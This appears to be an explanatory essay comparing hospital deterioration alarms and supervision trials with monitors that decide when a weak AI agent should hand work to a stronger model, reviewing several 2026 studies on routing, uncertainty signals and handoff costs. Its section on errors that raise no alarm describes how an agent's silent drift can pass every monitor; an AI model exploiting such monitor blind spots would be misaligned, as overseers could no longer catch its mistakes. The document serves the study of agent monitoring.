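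For every 1,000 patients, about 43 went to intensive care and 957 didn't. The alarm sounded for 18 of the 43 and for 100 (about 10%) of the other 957. Staff therefore received alarms about 118 patients, of whom 18 (15%) went to intensive care, while another 25 went there without any alarm. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had deteriorated and the alarm had the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would sound for 82 of those 200 and for 83 of the other 800. About half of the alarms would then be correct, because deterioration would be more common.

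Alarms can be worth answering even when most of them are false. By the threshold formula, checking a patient with a 15% chance of deteriorating is worthwhile if a missed deterioration is more than about seven times as bad as an unneeded check, and on a hospital ward it surely is. But the formula assumes that the check prevents the harm. In Bailey and colleagues' trial it apparently didn't, and even a true alarm is worth little if the check doesn't help the patient. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been for patients who really were ill but recovered with treatment on the ward.

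The developers had expected far fewer false alarms. In tests on old records, the alarm sounded for only 2.4% of the patients who didn't go to intensive care, compared with 10.4% in use. The difference is probably because the tests scored each of these patients on a single 24-hour period, whereas the working system recalculated the score whenever new data arrived and sounded if any score was too high. If each check had a 2.4% chance of a false alarm, five independent checks would produce at least one for 11% of patients. Successive readings from one patient aren't independent, so in practice it takes more than five checks to reach that rate.

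False alarms would add up in the same way if an alarm checked an AI agent after every step. With a 2.4% false-alarm rate per check, and if the checks were independent, it would interrupt about 70% of fifty-step runs in which nothing was wrong. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms over whole runs.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more patients, and some hospitals have had to accept many of both. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alarm system at Stanford Hospital. At its threshold, 20% of alarms were true, and the system caught 20% of the patients who deteriorated.

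Staff who keep getting false alarms may stop responding even to real ones, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Bedoya and colleagues found that nurses largely ignored an automated version of the original NEWS, and that doctors and nurses resented the number of alerts. Deaths and intensive care admissions didn't change.

### An alarm sent to the emergency team

Bailey's group then changed who received the alarm. In *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the alarm went to the mobile phone of the emergency team's nurse, who had no other patients and had to respond within 20 minutes. The trial used the same eight wards in early 2013, but the researchers randomised individual patients. Of the 571 patients who set off an alarm, the system alerted the nurse for 286 and hid the alarm from all clinical staff for the other 285.

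The alarm therefore no longer depended on a busy ward nurse or on that nurse's willingness to phone a doctor. Still, about 18% of patients in each group went to intensive care, and death rates were similar, at 7.3% when a nurse received the alarm and 7.7% when nobody did. Patients whose alarms reached a nurse did spend less time in hospital, averaging 8.4 days instead of 9.4.

The response seems to have changed the patients' care only slightly. The team's nurse phoned the patient's own doctor in 29% of cases, compared with 20% in the control group. More patients had their oxygen levels or heart rhythm monitored, but fewer started antibiotics (32% compared with 43%). Even a compulsory visit does little good if the visitor finds nothing to do, and when an alarm comes a day before any crisis, the patient may often look reasonably well.

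An alarm also can't add much where staff already call for help when they should. Ward staff could call the team themselves for patients in the control group, and did so for 16.5% of them within a day of the hidden alarm. The wards had also become more willing to call, with calls rising from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on deaths. Its results are consistent with anything from a halving of the odds of death to an increase of about three-quarters. By a rough calculation, a trial would need nearly 14,000 patients with alarms to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% fall in deaths from the control group's rate.

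### An alarm that a nurse checks first

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported a 16% fall at 19 northern California hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. Every hour, a computer estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. An estimate of 8% or more set off an alarm.

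These alarms went to specially trained nurses at another site, and the ward didn't see them. The remote nurses read the patient's record and, if necessary, contacted the emergency team's nurse at the hospital. That nurse did a standard assessment and contacted the patient's doctor, who could start treatment, arrange a transfer or call in specialists in end-of-life care. The remote nurses then followed the patient and checked that the hospital staff had done what the programme required.

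Kaiser Permanente (2020) presents this screening as a way to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. The system also raised few alarms, about one new alarm a day for every 35 patients. The trade-off was that it caught only 49% of the patients who deteriorated, and the rest still depended on somebody at the bedside.

The hospitals adopted the programme one after another between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who set off an alarm with patients who would have set one off if their hospital had already joined. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjusting for differences between the patients and for trends over time, they estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme. They estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients with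 an alarm.

There is reason to doubt that the programme caused all of the fall in mortality. Only the first three hospitals joined in random order, and the other 16 joined when it was convenient. The researchers also looked for changes in care that could explain the lower mortality, such as more frequent measurements or different treatments, and found no clinically significant ones. They concede that a wider change in the hospitals' culture may have been responsible.

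If the hospitals had generally been getting better, patients who never set off an alarm should have benefited too, but their risk of death fell by only about 3%, which could be chance. This is some evidence in the programme's favour, but it doesn't rule out an improvement that reached only the sickest patients, for example because the hospitals now had emergency nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own.

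### What the successful alarms had in common

These studies can look like a series of fixes, in which the alarm failed when it went to the ward, did slightly better when it went to the team, and worked once a nurse screened it and someone checked the response. The table also includes a British study, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, in which a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs to the emergency team.

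| Study | Who received the alarm | Comparison | Deaths with alarm sent | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Ward's charge nurse | Randomised wards | 11% | 10% |
| Kollef and colleagues | Emergency team's nurse | Randomised patients | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse, then the team's nurse | Hospitals before and after joining | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Subbe and colleagues | Emergency team | Two ward areas, before and after | 6.5% | 8.1% |

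The death rates aren't comparable across rows, because Subbe and colleagues counted all patients on the wards and the others counted only those with alarms. More importantly, the studies that found fewer deaths didn't randomise. A hospital that installs an alarm usually trains its staff and hires nurses at the same time, and in a before-and-after comparison the effects of all these changes are attributed to the alarm. So we can't tell how much of the pattern in the table comes from better alarm systems and how much from weaker study designs.

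The trials don't contradict Escobar and colleagues either. A 16% reduction is compatible with Kollef and colleagues' result and, only barely, with Bailey and colleagues'. Bedoya and colleagues' study is an exception, because it wasn't randomised and still found no effect. Its alarms went to the ward's own nurses, who ignored them.

Who receives the alarm probably matters, if only because someone with other patients to look after will sometimes put it aside. Whether the response is compulsory matters less than one might expect. In Bailey and colleagues' study, charge nurses had instructions to phone a doctor after every alarm. Kaiser added a second person who knew about the alarm and checked what had happened since. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* describes a hospital in Seoul that went further and activated the emergency team automatically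 when a patient's score was high. The team was activated sooner and patients did better, though this study wasn't randomised either.

Whether these systems succeeded seems to depend more on who handles the false alarms than on what share of the alarms are false, since most alarms in all of them were presumably false. A remote nurse can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes by reading a record, without involving the ward. But employing remote nurses takes money and scale. Kaiser spread the cost over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could do the same.

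*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found six AI alarm studies that reported deaths in hospital. Four had fewer deaths with the alarm, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

Newer studies haven't resolved the question of study design. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, includes a Canadian study of an alarm called CHARTwatch. The study compared 13,649 admissions to general medical wards, before and after the alarm was introduced, with 8,470 admissions to other wards that never had it. This is better than a plain before-and-after comparison because a general improvement in the hospital should show up on the other wards too. Randomised trials remain uncommon, though CONCERN, which drew its signal from nurses' record-keeping, is an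 important one.

A trial in London should separate the value of an alarm from the value of better measurement. According to the protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, all 200 patients wear sensors that continuously record their pulse, breathing and oxygen, but only half have sensors that send alerts. The trial is probably too small to show any effect on deaths.

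### A supervisor who is already there

If neither juniors nor alarms reliably summon a supervisor, a hospital can keep one present all the time. An attending who hears every plan might catch mistakes that a resident would never call about because they felt sure of the plan.

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) tested this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*. On work rounds, residents and interns (doctors in their first year of training) go from patient to patient and decide what to do that day. Each of the 22 attending physicians in the study spent one period joining these rounds for patients already on the ward and another staying away but available if needed, in random order.

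The teams made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the attending on rounds and 107.6 without. A 15% drop would be worthwhile, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). So the trial doesn't show whether attendings prevented errors, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

An attending on morning rounds can correct only the mistakes that come up there, not a wrong dose that an intern orders in the afternoon. Under the other arrangement, residents could still ask for help and attendings remained responsible for the patients. The trial therefore measured the value of adding supervision to a working system, much as Kollef and colleagues measured the value of adding an alarm on wards where nurses already called for help.

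Interns spoke less on rounds when the attending came, averaging 55 minutes instead of 64. Residents felt less autonomous, while attendings thought the care was better. An intern who talks less may be doing less of the reasoning and could be a weaker doctor in a few years, or may be learning by listening to somebody who knows more. Finn and colleagues didn't follow the interns into independent practice, so harm to their learning is a reasonable worry that nobody has measured.

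In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin and colleagues (2013) tested having a senior doctor present overnight in one unit of a university hospital in Philadelphia. They randomly assigned blocks of seven nights to one of two kinds of cover. In some blocks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) stayed in the hospital overnight. In the others, the residents on duty could phone the intensivist who had worked that day.

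Among 1,598 patients, the specialist's presence made no detectable difference to length of stay in the unit or survival. The estimated risk of death in the unit was 7% higher with a specialist present, with a plausible range from 10% lower to 28% higher. This null result is more informative than Finn and colleagues' because the range excludes a large reduction in deaths.

Residents in the trial could phone a specialist every night, so the results don't show that they can manage without one. The unit also had specialists during the day, who could set a plan for the evening, and nurses who watched patients far more closely than on an ordinary ward. In a hospital with none of this, a specialist on site at night might save many lives. Some patients also stayed long enough to have nights both with and without a specialist on site, which would make any real difference harder to see.

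The trial suggests that having a supervisor present adds little if one is already easy to reach, provided that the subordinates call. It didn't count how often the residents called or should have called, so it can't show whether they used the phone well or whether the specialists on site had few chances to change the outcome.

The worry about learning applies to an AI executor only while the developer is training it. If a supervisor always corrects the executor's mistakes before they have consequences, the executor may never learn to recognise them by itself.

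## Monitors that decide when an AI agent hands over

Developers have built monitors that bring in a stronger model without waiting for the AI agent to ask, much as a hospital alarm calls for help based on a patient's vital signs rather than relying on a junior doctor to ask. A monitor is a program that reads the agent's record, or signals from inside its model, and acts when they suggest trouble. It can switch models itself, whereas the alarm in St Louis depended on a busy nurse picking up a phone.

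*TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) groups handover systems by when they decide: before the task, after a fixed number of steps, at each step, or once enough evidence has built up. Earlier work dealt with single requests. RouteLLM picked a model before any model generated text, while FrugalGPT tried cheaper models first and stopped when a scorer accepted an answer.

### What the task description leaves out

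A monitor that decides before the task starts can use only the task description, which often isn't enough in programming. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Router* that when two bug reports look similar, one bug may be a typo and the other a fault that spans several modules. The difference shows up only when somebody opens the code, so their system lets the cheap model work for a few turns before deciding whether to hand over.

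Suppose that half the bugs behind a certain kind of report are typos and half are deep faults. The cheap model repairs 90% of the typos and 10% of the deep faults, so it averages 50%. The strong model repairs 80% of both, but its extra cost is worth 20 percentage points of success, which leaves it a net score of 60. A monitor with access only to the report therefore escalates every bug. If the monitor could tell the two kinds apart, it would leave the typos to the cheap model, scoring 90, and escalate only the deep faults, scoring 60, for an average of 75.

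Son and colleagues prove that extra information of this kind can never make the best possible decision worse. The proof assumes that the monitor uses the information perfectly, and it leaves out the cost of the exploration. That cost was small in their tests, where running GPT-5 mini on 500 bugs cost about $17, compared with $391 for the stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

After the exploratory turns, a separate 7-billion-parameter model reads the record and estimates the chance that the cheap model will eventually fix the bug. Son and colleagues trained this monitor on finished runs labelled as successes or failures. If the estimate is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise the strong model starts again from the original bug report, without the cheap model's notes, because reading them might lead it into the same mistakes.

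To test the system, Son and colleagues varied the threshold from escalating nothing to escalating everything, and plotted the share of bugs repaired against the cost. They measured the area under the curve on a scale where 1 means the strong model's success at the cheap model's price. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the area was 0.627 when the monitor read only the report and 0.780 when it also read two turns of work. With GPT-5 mini, the best monitor that read only the report scored 0.565, and reading four turns raised this to 0.709.

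These results come from only 100 bugs. Oddly, the extra turns improved the choice of model without improving the prediction it relied on. The monitor's AUROC for predicting the cheap model's success was about 0.6 whether or not the monitor had seen any work. Son and colleagues' explanation is that the two models solve different bugs, so a monitor can gain by leaving the cheap model the ones that only it can solve. The improvement could also be due to chance. On a separate set of bugs planted by researchers, reading GPT-5 mini's work made routing worse, and the area fell from 0.626 to at most 0.547. Looking at some work before deciding makes sense in principle, but the evidence that it helps this monitor is thin.

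### One uncertain step at a time

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, make a fresh decision at every step. The small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. Before the action takes effect, the monitor calculates how unsure the model was when it wrote it:

U = −(1 / L) × Σ log p

L is the number of tokens in the action, and p is the probability the small model gave to each token. U is the logarithm of perplexity. If an action has four tokens, each with a probability of 95%, U is about 0.05. If three have 90% and the fourth has 50%, U is about 0.25. When U is above the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch to choose that one action, and then the small model takes over again.

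Piatrashyn and colleagues first tested whether the model's reasoning or its action better indicates a bad step. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, as sensible or not. The perplexity of the action separated sensible steps from the rest with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the perplexity of the reasoning before it. One likely reason is that the action must match a command from a list, so doubt about wording adds less noise.

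They then ran 400 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| Who acts | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Large model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The monitor did at least as well as GPT-5.2 alone while making about 15% as many calls to it. But random calls achieved most of the same gain. The monitor's 3.8-point lead over random calls could be due to chance in this one comparison, although calling at uncertain steps beat calling at random ones in every pairing of models that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried. In MiniGrid, where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, the monitor raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random calls and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

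In ALFWorld, the calls clustered late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming less sure as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. A trigger like this can easily produce late calls. The large model also takes only one action per call, after which the small model may go back to what it was doing wrong.

Wang and colleagues also check every step, but their handover is permanent. Their comparison of the weak model's hidden states with those from past runs gives each new step an uncertainty score:

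score = (distance from successes)² − (distance from failures)²

A high score means the step looks more like the failures. The system runs the same kind of check before the first action, using the instruction and the opening screenshot.

An alarm that checks every step has many chances to go off in a run, so Wang and colleagues set the threshold from the highest score in each past run. If they want a quarter of runs to trigger a handover, they choose the threshold that a quarter of those highest scores exceed.

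On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 37.4% of tasks alone. When the monitor could hand tasks over to Claude Opus 5, the system solved 73.7% at $0.41 per task, compared with 72.9% at $0.51 for Opus alone. The system handed over 64% of tasks. When it sent the same share to Opus at random, it solved only 61.7%.

Only about half of that 12-point lead came from choosing which tasks to hand over and when. The rest came from a step after the handover. The small model kept monitoring Opus, and when the small model's hidden state resembled those from past failures, the system made Opus reconsider its next action. Without this step, success was 67.9%.

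A monitor can also work from behaviour alone. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes one called LivePlan, which checks each step a programming agent proposes against rules for ten kinds of behavioural drift. It blocks the step for some kinds of drift. An advisor model can then suggest a correction, but the agent keeps control of the task. LivePlan sets a waiting period between pieces of advice and limits how many steps in a row it can block, so a badly chosen rule can't stop the agent working altogether.

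### Warning signs that add up

Lei and Huang's system, TACIT-Switch, adds up signs over the run that an agent is stuck. A single repeated action is weak evidence, because an agent may have a good reason to open the same cupboard twice. If it has also tried two invalid commands and nothing in the room has changed for six steps, it is probably stuck.

In ALFWorld, the system tracks five signs of risk: repeated actions, short cycles of actions, uncertainty about the chosen action, invalid output, and steps that change nothing and earn no reward. It learns a weight for each sign from past runs, and the weights sum to 1. The risk from a step is the weighted sum of its signs, and the cumulative risk R is the total risk from all steps so far.

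The system combines R with an estimate of whether the strong model would succeed:

handoff score = P(strong model succeeds) × P(R has passed the handoff point)

The first probability depends on features of the task, such as the kind of object the agent has to move and whether the agent must heat or clean it. The second is the probability that the run has accumulated enough risk to justify a handover, assuming the strong model would succeed. The exact handoff point varies between tasks and nobody can observe it, so the system estimates a distribution for it. When the score reaches a set threshold, the strong model takes over for the rest of the task.

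In a hypothetical run, the weights are 0.4 for a repeated action, 0.3 for an invalid one and 0.3 for a step that changes nothing. The strong model has a 60% chance of success, and the threshold is 30%.

| Step | Warning signs | Risk added | Cumulative risk | Chance the handoff point has passed | Handoff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | No change | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2% | 1% |
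| 3 | Repeated action, no change | 0.7 | 1.0 | 35% | 21% |
| 4 | None | 0 | 1.0 | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | Invalid action, no change | 0.6 | 1.6 | 60% | 36% |

The strong model takes over after step 5. Under a rule that used only the latest step, the case for a handover would be weaker at step 5 than at step 3.

If the strong model had only a 25% chance of success, the score could never exceed 25%, however badly the run went. The small model would keep the task, and the operator wouldn't pay to run a strong model that would probably fail. This roughly applies the principle that escalating is worthwhile only if the supervisor is likely to do better.

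The cumulative risk can never fall, so an agent that gets into trouble, recovers and works well for ten steps still has the score it had when it was in trouble. A long but healthy run may also collect enough small signs of trouble to trigger a handover.

### Two kinds of run without a handoff

To learn the weights and handoff points, Lei and Huang ran both models on every training task from start to finish. With a 9-billion-parameter model as the small one and a 27-billion-parameter model as the strong one, the 100 ALFWorld training tasks divided like this:

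| Small model | Strong model | Tasks | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 43 | A handover could help, and roughly when |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 22 | No handover was needed at the risk this run reached |
| Fails | Fails | 35 | No evidence that a handover would help |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0 | No evidence that a handover would help |

For the 43 tasks that only the strong model solved, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read both runs and marked when the failure had become clear but recovery still looked possible. The other tasks have no such mark, but that alone doesn't justify labeling them all "no handoff".

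The 35 runs on which both models failed probably contain many repeated and invalid actions. If the system treated them as runs that didn't need help, heavy repetition would look harmless and the handoff point would be set too high. The system would then wait too long on tasks that the strong model could have completed.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they study how long patients take to relapse, because some patients who are well at the end of the study will relapse later, while others are cured. Lei and Huang borrow a statistical model designed for this problem. When both the weak and strong models succeed, the system infers that the handoff point lies above the risk the run reached. When the strong model fails, the result affects only the estimate of whether the strong model can do that sort of task, and the run's warning signs don't affect the handoff timing.

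The labels depend on a single attempt by the strong model, which may succeed or fail by luck. That attempt starts from the beginning, so it doesn't show whether the strong model could finish the task after the small model's mistakes. In a simulation, Lei and Huang found that reversing the strong model's result on 20% of tasks nearly tripled the error in the handoff score, while shifting 20% of the marked handoff times by one step hardly changed it. An operator with money for extra training runs would therefore do better to repeat the strong model's attempts than to mark the best handoff time more precisely.

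### Accumulated risk against the alternatives

Lei and Huang compared their system with one monitor of each of the other kinds on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 67 data-analysis tasks from the DABench benchmark. Costs are in units of one call to a 4-billion-parameter model.

| When the monitor decides | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | DABench success | DABench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (9B model alone) | 12.7% | 102 | 59.7% | 13 |
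| Before the task | 33.6% | 213 | 67.2% | 30 |
| After a fixed number of steps, as in SWE-Router | 35.8% | 206 | 67.2% | 28 |
| At each step, as in ReDAct | 31.3% | 168 | 67.2% | 24 |
| When risk has accumulated (TACIT-Switch) | 45.5% | 165 | 73.1% | 20 |
| Never (27B model alone) | 50.7% | 231 | 68.7% | 39 |

On ALFWorld, TACIT-Switch came within about five points of the strong model at 28% lower cost. It beat the SWE-Router baseline by 9.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 17.9. On DABench, it led the baseline by four tasks out of 67, but the interval runs from −3.0 to 14.9 points, so the true difference could be zero.

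SWE-Router, one of the baselines, was at a disadvantage. Son and colleagues designed it for programming, and Lei and Huang had to rebuild it without some of the original training data. On ALFWorld, where a run can last 50 steps, it made its decision after four, when many failures would not yet be visible. Its strong model also restarts the task, while TACIT-Switch's continues from the current state. Continuing saves work, but the strong model then has to work from another model's record, a drawback that *The Handoff Tax* (2026) examines.

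The comparison with the step-level monitor is also hard to interpret. TACIT-Switch scored 14 points higher on ALFWorld at almost the same cost, but it handed the strong model the rest of the task, while the step-level monitor handed over one action at a time. The advantage could come from adding up evidence across steps, from letting the strong model finish the task, or from both. Lei and Huang could have separated these effects by also testing a monitor that hands over permanently on the evidence of a single step, as Wang and colleagues' monitor does.

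In their simulation, which does separate the signals, cumulative risk predicted the small model's failure with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the latest step's risk and 0.61 for the task's features. This supports adding up the evidence, at least in a simulation where a run that has gone off track tends to stay off track.

A larger test on 274 ALFWorld tasks confirmed the ranking. TACIT-Switch solved 58.0%, the SWE-Router baseline 42.0% and the strong model alone 59.5%. But TACIT-Switch was less selective in this test, bringing in the strong model on 93% of tasks and saving only 12% of the cost of using it throughout. A subordinate that needs help that often is probably too weak for the work.

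### A belief that builds up as a model writes

Shaikh tested accumulation within a single answer. The junior was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the senior was the 7-billion-parameter version. The experiment used 257 short programming problems with tests to check the answers. Working alone, the junior solved 62.3% of them and the senior solved 80.9%.

As the junior wrote, the monitor recorded three signals for each token: the entropy, the probability of the chosen token, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. It averaged each signal over the answer so far. Shaikh then used these averages to fit an estimate of the probability that the finished program would pass its tests.

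The raw entropy signal was misleading in the middle of an answer. Failing answers had higher entropy than successful ones from about 5% of the way through, but between 25% and 55% the gap closed and briefly reversed, making failing answers look more certain. A monitor that reacted only to the current token would have stopped some correct programs and let some wrong ones continue.

The running averages retained the earlier evidence through this stretch. The belief's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end, levelling off in the middle but not falling. However, the belief is most accurate once the answer is finished, when there is nothing left to save.

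With a threshold of 50%, the monitor sent 37% of problems to the senior, on average 29% of the way through the junior's answer. The system solved 74.7% of the problems using 0.98 times as many tokens as the junior alone. Waiting for the junior to finish before deciding took 1.41 times as many tokens for about the same accuracy.

The figure of 0.98 times the small model's compute understates the compute used, because a token from the 7-billion-parameter model is counted the same as one from the small model. If answers are of similar length, about a quarter of the tokens came from the larger model. Weighting tokens by model size would put the figure nearer 1.9 times the small model's compute. Stopping early still saves compute compared with waiting, because the small model doesn't write the rest of a bad answer.

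The overall accuracy implies that the monitor rescued at least 32 of the 54 problems that only the senior could solve, and missed at most 22. That is a good result for such simple signals, but the answers were only about 60 tokens long on average. It doesn't show that the same averaged signals would work for an agent that writes thousands of tokens and uses tools in between.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

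A monitor can get a good AUROC without detecting that a run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs that the same agent tried to repair ten times each. It repaired the first nine times and the second once. A monitor that gives every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. But it can't predict which attempts at the same bug will fail, because it gives them all the same score.

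Real tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In the runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared in an ordinary AUROC came from different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Probes of hidden states did no better, although *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that a model's internal activations predict failure earlier than its behaviour does. The signals were stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

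This matters less for handovers than for stopping doomed runs to save money, the use Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues mainly had in mind. They estimate that early stopping saves money only if the AUROC within a task is about 0.84 to 0.93. An operator choosing between two models gains just by sending the hard tasks to the stronger one. But if the monitor only recognises hard tasks, the operator could use it to choose the model at the start, and every step the weaker model takes before a handover is wasted.

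Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of handovers matters. They took the tasks that their monitor handed over most often and shuffled the times of the handovers. The system solved 64.6% of these tasks at $0.67 each with the monitor's own timing, and 60.4% at $0.79 each with shuffled timing. The monitor's timing did better on both measures, though the difference in success rate is small and could be due to chance.

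Whether early evidence is useful also depends on the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure of token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. By the end, the AUROC for stated confidence had reached 0.85. If a monitor had flagged every run with stated confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs would have failed, only slightly above the 62% failure rate for all runs.

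Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and the average was 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search doesn't help predict the outcome if the agent is about to abandon that line. Even the best way of combining confidence over time raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62.

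The same signal was more useful in command-line work, where an agent's changes to files persist. For GLM-4.7, one of the models, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72 on these tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 in web research. A cumulative score like TACIT-Switch's therefore makes most sense where mistakes leave lasting damage. In web research, an agent can drop a bad search without lasting harm, but the score would still include warnings from that search.

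### Errors that raise no alarm

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes two ways long runs go wrong. In a progress stall, the agent loops, repeats itself or changes nothing that matters. In silent semantic drift, each action looks reasonable, but the agent is no longer doing what the user wanted, so the rest of the run is useless.

Monitors are much better placed to catch stalls than mistakes that look like normal progress. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a client the March invoice, and the agent opens last year's folder by mistake. It finds an invoice for March, attaches it and sends the email. Nothing repeats, every command is valid and every click changes the screen. If the agent is also sure of each click, TACIT-Switch's five ALFWorld signs all stay near zero, and so does the handoff score, however capable the strong model is. ReDAct would measure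 low perplexity at every step, and even the agent's hidden states may look like those of a successful run.

Catching such an error requires comparing the work with the request. In DABench, TACIT-Switch does include a sign for proposals that don't match the task. Wang and colleagues have a strong model divide each task into smaller goals, each with a condition that it can check on a screenshot. Without any handovers, this raised the small model's success on OSWorld from 37.4% to 41.2%, at a total cost of $0.14 per task. But a check can only catch errors that its condition covers. If the condition is that the email has the March invoice attached, an email with last year's March invoice would pass.

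## What the supervisor inherits and what it can still rescue

An escalation can come at a good moment and still fail, because the stronger model has to start from where the weaker one stopped. It inherits the files the weaker model changed and usually a long record of that model's reasoning and attempts. Ganz and colleagues at Amazon measured how much this matters in *The Handoff Tax*.

They used two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker model in each pair started on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger one took over at one of seven points. These ranged from very early in the task to the median length of the weaker model's runs on bugs of similar difficulty.

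The stronger model always inherited the weaker model's changes to the files. It also received the full record, a summary by the weaker model, a summary it wrote itself, or just a note that an earlier agent had worked on the task. The experiment included 58,000 runs, counting switches in both directions and runs where each model worked alone. The table covers only bugs where a handoff took place, and its results are averaged over the seven points.

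| What the stronger model received | Claude pair: repaired | Claude pair: cost | GPT pair: repaired | GPT pair: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handoff (weaker model alone) | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| File changes and full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| File changes and weaker model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| File changes and its own summary | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
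| File changes only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Nothing (restart from the original task) | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| No handoff (stronger model alone) | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Ganz and colleagues express the results as a share of the quality gap between the two models:

share recovered = (handoff − weaker alone) / (stronger alone − weaker alone)

The stronger model recovered more of the gap when given only the file changes (64% in the Claude pair and 84% in the GPT pair) than when given the full record (47% and 36%). Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, which was 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 for GPT (9.2 to 15.4).

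For Claude, restarting was cheaper and better than continuing from the full record. The restart figures are calculated by adding the cost of the weaker model's abandoned work to the stronger model's usual cost, not measured in actual runs. Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from scratch would cost only $1.12. For GPT, continuing from the full record was 15 cents cheaper than restarting but repaired 16 fewer bugs per hundred.

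Haiku took about 47 steps before the handoff, which cost about $0.18. Opus then took about 27 steps, compared with 31 when it worked alone, so Haiku's work saved it only four steps. But each of those steps cost more than twice as much as usual, because Opus was also processing Haiku's long record.

All the Claude handoffs cost more than using Opus from the start, but starting with Haiku can still save money because Haiku finishes some tasks without a handoff. If every task had these average costs, a system that restarted with Opus would be cheaper than Opus alone as long as it escalated fewer than 64% of tasks. If it passed Opus the full record instead, the limit would be 26%.

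### Anchoring on someone else's mistake

A strong model does worse with more information, Ganz and colleagues suggest, because the weaker model's mistakes anchor it to ideas it wouldn't have had by itself. Suppose Haiku has misdiagnosed a bug and rewritten the wrong function. The full record contains a plausible argument for Haiku's diagnosis, and nothing in it marks where Haiku stopped and Opus began. If Opus sees only the changed files, it has to work out the cause of the bug for itself.

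The GPT results fit this explanation. Sol took about seven steps after receiving Luna's full record, by the same kind of subtraction, compared with 15 when it received only the files and 17 when it worked alone. It seems to have accepted much of Luna's work and finished quickly. Luna's record was only about ten steps long, so its length probably wasn't the problem. But Opus took about 27 steps with or without Haiku's record, so the Claude results don't suggest that Opus did the same.

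Nobody has tested the anchoring explanation directly. One could correct the wrong diagnosis in a record, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the stronger model does better. Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work. This raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%, though the message didn't ask Opus to check that work.

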